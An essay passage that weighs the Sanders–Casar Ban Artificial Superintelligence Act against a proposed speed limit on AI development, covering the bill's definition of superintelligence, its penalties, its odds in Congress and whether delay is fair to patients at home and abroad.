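On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed that Congress make the choice to hold back. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had rules and a review process. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who thinks superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games."

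The bill covers both parts of the argument about delay. If Congress passed it, the decision to hold back would come from legislators whom the cancer patient and the nurse can vote out. The pause would end once the new rules were in place, though a slow department could prolong it. The ban has no end date, but a later Congress could repeal it. The bill also addresses foreign rivals by making it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere.

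The bill's definition of superintelligence may be too broad. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), includes systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Someone could argue that existing models already do this, so a ban meant to prevent a future danger might also outlaw tools that people now use. The ban's scope is especially important because individuals could face up to 20 years in prison and companies could be dissolved. Cappelletti reported that the bill faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress. If it failed, its failure wouldn't amount to permission to build superintelligence, since members might reject it because of the definition or the penalties.

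A limit on pace would be less drastic. The SAFE AI Act would let the government restrict how fast capabilities grow, and Amodei proposed in November that Congress set speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development entirely. He still thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. A speed limit would give legislators more time to learn about the risk than they would have without one, and patients wouldn't have to wait as long as they would under a pause. But a vote only on speed wouldn't decide whether companies may build superintelligence at all, so a company that kept to the limit couldn't claim that Congress had decided that question.

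Neither law would give people abroad a vote. A cancer patient in Nairobi might die waiting for a drug that an American limit on the pace of AI development had delayed. But she may already have to wait when the FDA spends another year reviewing an American drug, and few people think the agency needs Kenya's permission for that.
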